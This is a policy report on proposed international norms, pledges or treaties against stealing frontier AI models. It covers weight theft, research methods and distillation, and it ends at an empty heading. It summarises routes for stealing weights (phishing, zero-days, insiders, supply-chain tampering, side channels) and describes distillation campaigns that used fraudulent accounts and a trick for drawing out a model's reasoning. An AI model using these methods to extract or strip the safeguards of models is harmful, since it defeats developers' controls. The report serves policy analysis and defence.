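# Proposals for international norms or agreements against stealing frontier AI models

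## Frontier models, how they can be stolen, and what a norm or agreement is

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Only a few companies can afford to build one, but the finished model is a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Some analysts therefore want rival states, especially the United States and China, to make a no-theft commitment, which is a promise not to steal another state's frontier models or support others who do. Few proposals explicitly name such a commitment, and most of those are short. What the commitment would require of a government depends on what can be stolen, how it could be stolen, and how formal the promise would be.

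### Weights and the cost of training

Most frontier models are large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time. Each model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model. Their computers run huge amounts of text through it, compare its predictions with the text that actually follows, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error.

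*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research organization RAND, explains why the weights are the natural target. Reproducing a model from scratch takes the computing power, data and methods that went into it, while someone with a copy of the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and a knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The study cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words; a thousand tokens make about 750 words). At those prices, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

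Training has become much more expensive since then. Drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive single training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4. These estimates are very uncertain, and they leave out most of what a developer spends, because the final run follows a long series of experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of this spending. Budgets have kept growing. Epoch AI's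 *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that figure covers the whole company, not one model.

Theft also ends the developer's control over how people use the stolen copy. A company that offers its model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can do neither when the copy runs on someone else's machines. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

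A thief who steals a model's weights does not gain the ability to build the next model. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), stolen weights can be used immediately, while stolen research methods are useful over several generations of models, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to apply them.

### Routes of theft

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights. For each one, they estimated how likely an attacker of a given strength would be to succeed. They counted an attempt as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. They also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defenses, so an attacker's odds against a well-guarded AI developer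 should be lower.

The most familiar way to steal a model is to break into the developer's network. The attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password, or exploits a flaw in the company's software, then extends that access until they reach the servers that hold the weights. Even an amateur has a 40 to 60 percent chance of some success by tricking staff. Finding and using a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, takes more skill, but a capable state agency's estimated chance of success is above 80 percent. Getting the weights out is harder than with most secrets, because they take up terabytes and a company can watch for a transfer of that size or physically throttle it. But a commercial model has to stay online for its customers, so the developer cannot disconnect the servers.

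A recruited insider already has access that an outsider would have to gain. Bribery and extortion are each rated 60 to 80 percent likely to succeed for criminal syndicates and ordinary state operations, and higher for a state's top-priority operations. States are better than criminals at planting an agent as a job candidate, with the chance of success rated at less than 20 percent for criminals and more than 80 percent for a top-priority state operation. The experts disagreed on much, but they generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

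AI developers also depend on chips, cloud services, building equipment and open-source code that other people make. An attacker can tamper with one of these and wait for the developer to install it. Nevo and colleagues rate such attacks as very likely to work for states. Citing a report by the firm Gladstone AI, Arnold (2025) adds in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Chinese-made components in American data centers could serve as back doors, and that developers have few alternatives because China dominates the hardware supply chain.

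Physical attacks range from doctored cables to armed raids. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into. Spies can also infer information from a machine's power draw or electromagnetic emissions without accessing its data directly. Arnold mentions an attack that reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone. Nevo and colleagues estimate that a top-priority state operation would have a 60 to 80 percent chance of success with an armed break-in and a 20 to 40 percent chance with a military takeover of the site.

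The list also includes distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and requires no access to the weights. Real operations would combine several of these methods. About a dozen of the 38 methods are probably beyond any criminal group but within the reach of states. A no-theft commitment would therefore apply to states, the attackers a company is least able to stop alone, but not to independent criminals.

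### RAND's security levels

To define "secure" precisely, Nevo and colleagues sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop attacks in the class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Who it typically includes | Rough scale of one operation | Level that should stop it |
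|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
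| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL1 requires little more than sensible use of commercial security products. At SL2, the weights are kept only on servers, never on staff laptops, and outsiders test the defenses. SL3 adds protection against insiders. Employees work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive access needs more than one person's approval. In the study, protection against the strongest attackers relies on measures that the industry did not yet have, such as fully isolated networks and special hardware that runs a model without ever releasing its weights. Even SL5 is defined cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations, whereas an SL4 system "can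 likely" stop most standard ones.

The gap between SL4 and SL5 matters for diplomacy. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. If a government came to see a rival's frontier model as one of the most valuable targets in the world, SL4 would no longer be enough to protect it.

Developers do not seem close to that point. The clearest public estimate comes from Thiergart, who judged in May 2025 that most leading labs were just completing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well behind. This was her impression from dealing with the companies, which do not publish such ratings, and she co-leads a task force that pushes for American labs to be able to reach SL5. Gladstone AI's verdict in April 2025, "the security equivalent of swiss cheese," was harsher (quoted in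 Arnold).

The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the scale from weights to research methods, thought most frontier developers might already be taking the measures required by the scale's lower levels. They expected the top two levels to change how a company works, with shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and they doubted companies could do all of this without government help. A detailed specification for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, reached only its first revision in 2026. This evidence suggests the industry is still some way from being able to withstand theft attempts by a determined major power, though it doesn't rate any particular lab.

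### What thieves have taken so far

The best documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked as a software engineer at Google. Ding copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers to a personal account while building ties with technology companies in China. Thiergart wrote that he took more than 500 documents from a company that others regard as a leader in security. US prosecutors charged Ding in 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

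The case is strong evidence that a single insider can take valuable material out of a well-defended company. It is weaker evidence about states, because economic espionage under American law requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that the government ordered it. Ding took designs for the machinery that trains and runs models, not model weights.

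Weights have leaked too, but onto the open internet, where anyone could download them. Nevo and colleagues count at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. They point to a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

The public record contains no confirmed case of a state stealing frontier weights. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his April 2026 testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) described smuggled chips, recruited researchers and American companies' complaints that Chinese firms had trained models on their outputs. He named no stolen weights, though one would expect to hear of such a case there. He thought China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently, partly because its companies compete on cheap, freely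 available models and partly because its government distrusts American ones. He thought this was changing as the best models began to offer an advantage in hacking. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release, so a foreign government that wanted to learn the model's abilities would have to steal it.

The lack of publicly known thefts is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts who spoke to Nevo and colleagues said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. According to Arnold, Gladstone AI went further and said that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to some American labs' weights. That claim is an inference about capability, and nobody has backed it with a public example.

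### Why some writers look to diplomacy

The case for diplomacy starts from the possibility that even very expensive defenses will fail against the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no one could then protect an internet-connected model from such attackers, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and install. American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program have both suffered severe breaches despite their money and secrecy. Strong security also slows developers down. Thiergart warned that the strict separation of information usual in secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity more than they could bear, and left open whether a developer at SL5 could keep running its models for users at all. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and officials what mattered most for AI security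 in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. A no-theft commitment, like deterrence, aims to change the attacker's decision, but does so through a bargain.

### Norm, pledge and treaty

Ding was convicted under American criminal law, which binds individuals whom American authorities can arrest. A no-theft commitment would bind governments, which currently face few constraints on spying. No treaty generally forbids it in peacetime, and most states that are capable of it do it. An exception for frontier models could take three forms.

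A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how states should behave. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and one common explanation is that leaders have come to see such use as unacceptable, regardless of the law. Similarly, under a norm against model theft, intelligence services would refrain from stealing model weights because they expected their rivals to do the same and expected an outcry if they broke the norm. States cannot create a norm by signing a document, and it is often hard to tell whether one exists until someone breaks it.

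A political pledge is an explicit promise between governments that carries no legal force, usually made in a joint statement or a leaders' communiqué. One example is the 2015 promise by the United States and China not to hack companies for commercial gain. Leaders can make a pledge quickly and leave its terms vague, which helps when the two sides distrust each other, but their successors can also drop it quickly. A government that breaks a pledge damages its reputation and may face retaliation from the other side.

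A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Its drafters have to define what counts as a frontier model and as stealing one, and they may add verification, which lets each side check that the other is complying. Breaching a treaty violates international law, and a serious breach can entitle the injured party to suspend its own obligations. Negotiating a treaty takes time, and in the United States a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

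"Agreement" can mean a pledge or a treaty. Norms and agreements also overlap, since a pledge that governments keep for long enough may become a norm, and a treaty may formalize a norm that states already follow.

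## What a ban on theft would cover: weights, research methods and distillation

A no-theft commitment could protect three things: a model's weights, the methods and know-how used to build it, and its answers, which a rival can use to train its own model (distillation). A ban would work differently for each, as four cases show: a spy agency copies weights from a developer's server; a state buys weights that criminals stole; an engineer takes a former employer's methods to a foreign company; and a company queries a rival's model through false accounts and trains its own model on the answers. The public dispute between Washington and Beijing in 2026 has been almost entirely about distillation through false accounts.

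### Weights: a clear act that is easy to hide

A spy agency that copies weights from a server has clearly taken a private file without permission. Drafters of a ban could borrow a definition of the protected file from the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before the US Congress. The bill applies to "closed-source" models, whose owners keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through an interface that the owner controls. It does not cover open-weight models, which anyone may download. The drafters would still have to decide how capable a model must be to count as a frontier model, and whether the ban covers the unfinished versions that developers save during training.

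A state would find it easier to hide a breach than to argue that the rule did not apply. It could hire private hackers and deny any link to them, and the developer might never notice the copy. The wording could also leave loopholes. The 2015 pledge, for example, covered only hacking for commercial gain. Under similar wording, a government that copied a frontier model could say it wanted the model for defense, or to find out how dangerous it was. A ban on copying would also not cover an intruder who secretly ran the model on the developer's machines without copying it.

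A ban on carrying out or supporting theft might not cover a state that buys stolen weights. If the state ordered the theft in advance, it plainly supported the thieves. But if criminals stole the weights on their own initiative and then offered them for sale, the state could claim that it had supported nobody. In domestic law, the US Economic Espionage Act also punishes buyers, covering anyone who knowingly "receives, buys, or possesses" a stolen trade secret for a foreign government's benefit. An agreement could similarly forbid states to acquire or use weights they know were stolen.

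It would be hard to prove that a government knew the weights it bought were stolen. It could buy them through a front company, and the seller could train the model a little further so that the file no longer matched the original. Criminals might also publish the weights instead of selling them, as happened when Meta's language model leaked in 2023. Governments would then have to ignore a file that hobbyists all over the world already had, and few probably would. No state is publicly known to have bought stolen frontier weights, so this part of a ban would be a precaution.

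### Methods that leave with an engineer

Theft of methods can be harder to prove than it was in the case of Linwei Ding, who was convicted after a trial in which prosecutors could show the jury which of Google's files Ding had copied. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* cites the case as part of a long American complaint about Chinese theft of intellectual property. An engineer who copies nothing can still go abroad remembering which of ten approaches to training worked and why the other nine failed, and that knowledge may be worth more than the documents.

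American law protects trade secrets but lets workers take their general skill and experience to a new employer, and courts must draw the line between the two case by case. Under federal trade-secret law, a court cannot stop someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. An international rule against hiring engineers for what they know would therefore forbid hiring that the United States allows at home.

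A state that wanted a rival's methods could obey a ban on theft and still get many of them. It could hire the rival's researchers at high salaries and let its companies ask them for advice. A company accused of using a stolen method could answer that it had read about the idea in a paper or discovered it independently, and this would often be true. Theft of a method is therefore harder to prove than theft of weights, which can match the original number for number.

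A ban could protect only a fairly narrow part of research methods. Governments could promise not to break in for confidential code and documents, and not to pay or coerce employees to copy them. That would cover an employee acting for a foreign intelligence service, but not an engineer hired in the ordinary way. This leaves out a good deal of value because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out, research methods stay useful over several generations of models.

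### How distillation works at scale

Distillation requires only a large number of answers from a stronger model, so it can be done without breaking in or recruiting anyone. Developers routinely distill their own models. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google, for example, distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and that academics commonly distill commercial models in their research.

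The accusation against Chinese companies concerns how they gained access to models and how heavily they used them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleged that three Chinese developers ran campaigns against its Claude models, together using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
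|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Anthropic says the three developers got around this through resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

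A single distillation prompt can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might want. The campaigns were detectable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The distillers used some answers directly as training text. They also had Claude write tasks for another model to practice on, or grade answers so that a model in training could learn from the scores. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

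Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is decent evidence of who sent the requests, but weaker evidence of how much the answers helped. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1 percent, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much either company's models improved. Anthropic also has a stake as a competitor and as a supporter of chip export controls, which it used these findings to defend. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written after the first government action in April, noted that the debate so far had rested on disclosures by the targeted companies, and that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese lab.

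### Washington's charges and Beijing's reply

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo in which he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems." He wrote that they used proxy accounts to avoid detection and that distillation let them "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models," as quoted by ASIS International. He said the administration would share information with American developers and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The next day, the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House claim "pure slander."

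In July, a senior White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies whose covert distillation campaigns "cross the line into IP theft" (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). His phrase implies that some distillation is not theft, but it doesn't define which kinds are.

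On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the fullest American account, a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it left out the cost of the data the company had obtained by distillation.

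The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness." The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that this means awareness, not direction, and that even the awareness is only "likely." The distinction matters for a no-theft commitment because a government that promises not to steal models or support those who do would not clearly break its promise by knowing what private companies are doing.

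Some of the advisory's details are puzzling. The models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not released until August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI licensed for anyone to build on. These entries do not disprove the main charge, which matches what Anthropic had reported in February, but they suggest that the agencies took little care to distinguish forbidden distillation from permitted distillation.

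Beijing answered the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning asked Washington to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China," according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). The commerce ministry gave a longer reply, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Its spokesperson said that the allegations had no basis in fact or law, that distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, and that American companies' own research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. The spokesperson also objected to the rules the Chinese companies were accused of breaking, calling broad geographic restrictions in user agreements unfair terms imposed by companies that abuse a dominant position. China would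 take countermeasures if Washington acted against its companies, the spokesperson said, but was willing to discuss the subject in the AI dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to hold.

The ministry had taken much the same line in July. In a note on its translation of that statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, Georgetown's research center CSET observed that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. Although the denial would matter in court, the second argument matters more in a negotiation, because it means that Beijing does not accept that distilling American models would be wrong even if Chinese companies had done it.

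### Whether distillation is theft

The argument for calling distillation theft is that the company doing it gets part of the benefit of another company's research without paying for it, and gains access to the model by lying about its identity and location. Anthropic also argued that models built this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

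But the distiller copies no file, and the developer still has everything it had before. The distiller may even have paid for the answers, since the agencies described Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk. Ownership of the answers is also unclear. American copyright law protects works by human authors, so text that a model wrote on its own may belong to nobody, and Johnson described the wider question of who owns the data in AI systems as fraught. American developers are in a weak position to object, because they trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

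Beijing's position would make distillation lawful outright and treat the bar on Chinese customers as the real abuse. Its strongest argument is that everyone distills models. The comparison with American companies is less persuasive, because the Chinese models they distill are largely open-weight ones, which their developers invite others to use and which nobody needs a false account to distill. In its reply, the ministry addresses the false accounts only by attacking the restrictions that made them necessary.

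Few people on the American side want to ban distillation itself either. Anthropic and the three agencies all call the technique legitimate, and the House bill describes training that respects the owner's terms as an important research method. Maldonado wrote in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that existing American laws on computer fraud and trade secrets were probably not enough to deal with coordinated, state-affiliated extraction, but urged Congress to regulate the fraud rather than the technique. On this view, distillation becomes an offense when it is done without the developer's permission, for example by sending a million questions through false accounts. Any ban would therefore have to specify which permissions count, and most of those now come from companies' terms of service.

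### The definition in the House bill

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act shows how hard it is to draft a ban on model theft. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Congress had still not passed it in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged lawmakers to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In October, Johnson (2026) reported on a separate proposal in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. It would have NIST, the federal standards agency, help developers counter these attacks.

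As introduced, the House bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent or unauthorized credentials.
- It violates terms of use that specifically forbid training another model on the answers.

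Officials may infer the purpose from signs such as the volume and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular skills, coordination between accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar signs to identify the Chinese campaigns.

Despite its title, the bill does not seem to cover the theft of weights from a server. Its statement of purpose mentions weights, but the definition applies to "such querying," and this kind of theft does not involve querying the model. Other American laws already deal with break-ins.

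Maldonado's main objection is that the definition is too broad, because breaking a company's terms of service is enough to meet it. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies, change often, and forbid much that poses little or no security risk. Under the bill's text, a small German company would meet the third condition if it paid for an ordinary account under its own name and trained a customer-service model on the answers, in breach of the terms. Because the bill counts any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack as an "entity of concern," the company could end up on a public list of attackers and face sanctions. Maldonado would require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which would exclude the German company but still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described.

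Maldonado also wants a public summary of the evidence behind each name on the list, explicit protection for academic research and security testing, and an explanation of how the US government's own AI work fits the standard. The Defense Department wants models without usage limits that could restrict lawful military applications, and commercial models refuse many military requests, so officials have a reason to use training to get around the refusals. Maldonado regards distilling a model the government has lawfully bought as quite different from fraud, but thinks Congress should say so.

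These points would be harder to leave unresolved in an agreement with China. The bill protects only models with American owners, and it exempts authorized American intelligence activities from its sanctions. Congress can legislate on those terms, but China would have no reason to accept them. A version that applied equally to both countries would bind American agencies too.

### The choice for a negotiator

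The simplest agreement would forbid governments from copying each other's weights or knowingly acquiring stolen ones. Both sides would understand it, and it would restrain intelligence services, which governments control directly. But it would not cover the conduct that Washington complains about most, and there is no confirmed case of a state stealing frontier weights. It would also favor the United States. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the agreement would mostly protect American weights, and Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return.

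Adding distillation to the ban would address the American complaint but require major concessions from Beijing. Beijing would have to accept as wrongdoing what it has publicly called normal business. It would also have to police private companies, because a promise about the state's own behavior would not bind them. In effect, it would be enforcing American companies' terms of service, including the ones that exclude Chinese customers. If Beijing agreed at all, it would probably want those exclusions relaxed.

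A rule against fraudulent access, along the lines of Maldonado's definition, looks like the most promising middle course. Each government would agree to stop its companies from using false accounts to extract a rival's model systematically, and distillation with permission would remain lawful. The advantage over a ban on copying weights is that distillation passes through the developer's servers, so the developer has records of it, whereas a skilled spy may copy a file without the owner noticing. Just Security suggested a bargain of this kind with the Chinese labs themselves, in which Washington could hold back sanctions if the labs gave up their account networks and made verifiable commitments. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the administration had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation,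 so it could still use the threat as leverage.

The middle course has loopholes too. A company can buy answers from a reseller in a third country and say it did not know how the reseller got them. It can also distill an open-weight model whose developer distilled Claude or GPT, and so gain some of the same abilities without contacting an American server. Just Security cited research suggesting that capabilities already spread among Chinese labs in this way.

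A negotiator could instead leave distillation to the developers, who can do more to stop it than to stop a determined intelligence service. CTB with Zhou Zhou reported that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had been a way to draw out the model's reasoning. The three agencies recommended subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Such defenses make distillation slower and more expensive, and the better they work, the less distillation an agreement limited to weights would leave unchecked.

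## A separate pledge between rivals or among allies

An agreement could be limited to a promise not to steal AI models. The United States and China could make that promise to each other, as they did for commercial hacking in September 2015. Or the United States and its allies could adopt a norm among themselves and use it to pressure other states.

Hardly anyone has proposed a separate pledge in writing, either between rivals or among allies. Maldonado's July 2026 article on the House bill contains the only clear call for one that names AI models, though others may exist. In one paragraph, it calls on Washington to develop common norms with its allies. Nobody seems to have published draft wording for a US-China pledge confined to model theft. The industry analyst Paul Triolo comes close, but would make model theft one of several red lines in a wider crisis mechanism, according to Brookings'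 *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) mentions the American accusations of model theft but proposes safety reviews of models before release, not a pledge about theft. The 2015 pledge is therefore the best guide to how a separate one would work, because it has both a text and a track record.

### The bargain of September 2015

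The United States had complained for years that Chinese state hackers were stealing from American companies. It accepted hacking for national security and objected only to hacking for commercial gain, as Burke (2021) explained for the Carnegie Endowment in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*.

The pledge followed more than a year of American pressure. In May 2014, the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. In April 2015, President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. By that summer, news reports said he was about to use it against Chinese companies, just before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. A week before the visit, Obama told American business leaders that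 the planned measures would show this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset," as quoted in FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). According to *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper by Segal and Laskai, Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate because sanctions would have overshadowed the visit.

The two governments agreed, in a single sentence of the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit, that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property," including trade secrets and "other confidential business information." The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, to hold ministerial meetings twice a year to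 review those answers, and to set up a hotline. They did not provide for inspections or penalties, and neither leader said how to distinguish commercial hacking from national security hacking.

The two presidents described the promise slightly differently. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), the transcript in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Obama limited it to theft "for commercial advantage." Xi, speaking through an interpreter, said that both governments would not "engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual properties," and did not mention motive. He may only have been summarizing loosely. Obama added that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and that he would keep the power to impose sanctions.

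### What the hackers did next

FireEye, an American security company, reviewed 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). American security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China seemed to be keeping its promise, in a story Fortune published as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

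The record is fairly good evidence that Chinese hacking changed, but the timing makes it hard to give the pledge much credit. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. FireEye attributed it to Xi's reorganization of the military, the public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American indictments and threats of sanctions, and called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes." A further dip just before the visit may have been meant to avoid embarrassment. The figures also count entries into networks, which need not involve theft, and include only those that FireEye could see. Segal and Laskai noted experts' warnings that the hackers might simply have become harder to trace.

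The hacking also continued. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group entered the network of an American technology company and began collecting data about navigation software, apparently to send it out. FireEye wrote that such cases were hard to classify without knowing what happened to the data, because navigation technology has both military and commercial uses.

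The American accusation that China had broken the pledge took shape slowly. In November 2017, the Justice Department indicted three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, for hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, which develops satellite positioning technology. The US Trade Representative's office said in spring 2018 that China had violated the agreement, but in July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" compliance, as Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, reported. That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency (NSA) said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*

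Joyce's two statements are compatible, since China could have hacked less and still broken its promise. But a breach was hard to prove. *Careful what you wish for*, an April 2018 report by the Washington think tank CNAS, found fairly little evidence of intrusions that had blatantly broken the agreement's terms since the summit. CNAS thought Chinese hackers were exploiting the agreement's loose wording.

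Segal and Laskai offered two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop. It was already moving the work from noisy military units to the more skilled Ministry of State Security, and the pledge let it win diplomatic credit for the lull during the move. Or Beijing may have decided it had little to gain by complying once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. Burke added that Xi may have regarded the understanding as a personal one with Obama, which lapsed when Obama left office.

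If the first explanation is right, a new pledge on AI models would mainly lead to quieter theft. If the second is right, a pledge could work for a time, but it would depend on the rest of the relationship, including tariffs and chip controls.

### A short life and many copies

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, called the pledge "short-lived and unenforceable" in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Kimmel objected mainly that neither country trusts the other to judge "intent," and said that agreements on frontier AI will face the same problem.

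Burke judged the pledge more favorably, based on its effect on other governments. It was the first time a Chinese leader had accepted the American distinction between commercial and national security hacking. Within weeks, several American allies sought the same promise from China, which eventually made similar agreements with the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Two months after the summit, the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, adopted almost identical language at Antalya in Turkey. Burke argued that they would probably not have done so without the US-China understanding. The G20 version was slightly stricter because it omitted "knowingly" from its statement that no country should "conduct or support" such theft.

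The record is consistent with both verdicts. What spread was mostly the commitment's wording, and China signed several versions and then, according to the United States, resumed commercial hacking. Burke also doubted that the commitment could become a real norm without firm support from both countries. Still, the wider agreement let critics accuse Beijing of breaking a promise to the whole G20, which is a more serious charge than ignoring an American preference.

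Calling the pledge "short-lived" is about right, since the public accusations began within three years. It is less certain that the pledge was "unenforceable", because the United States had not really tested whether it could enforce it. Obama had created the power to impose sanctions, but Segal and Laskai were still urging American officials to "move past indictment" and punish the companies that benefited from stolen secrets. Indictments alone were a weak penalty, because the accused hackers were unlikely ever to face trial in the United States.

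### Rewriting the sentence for frontier models

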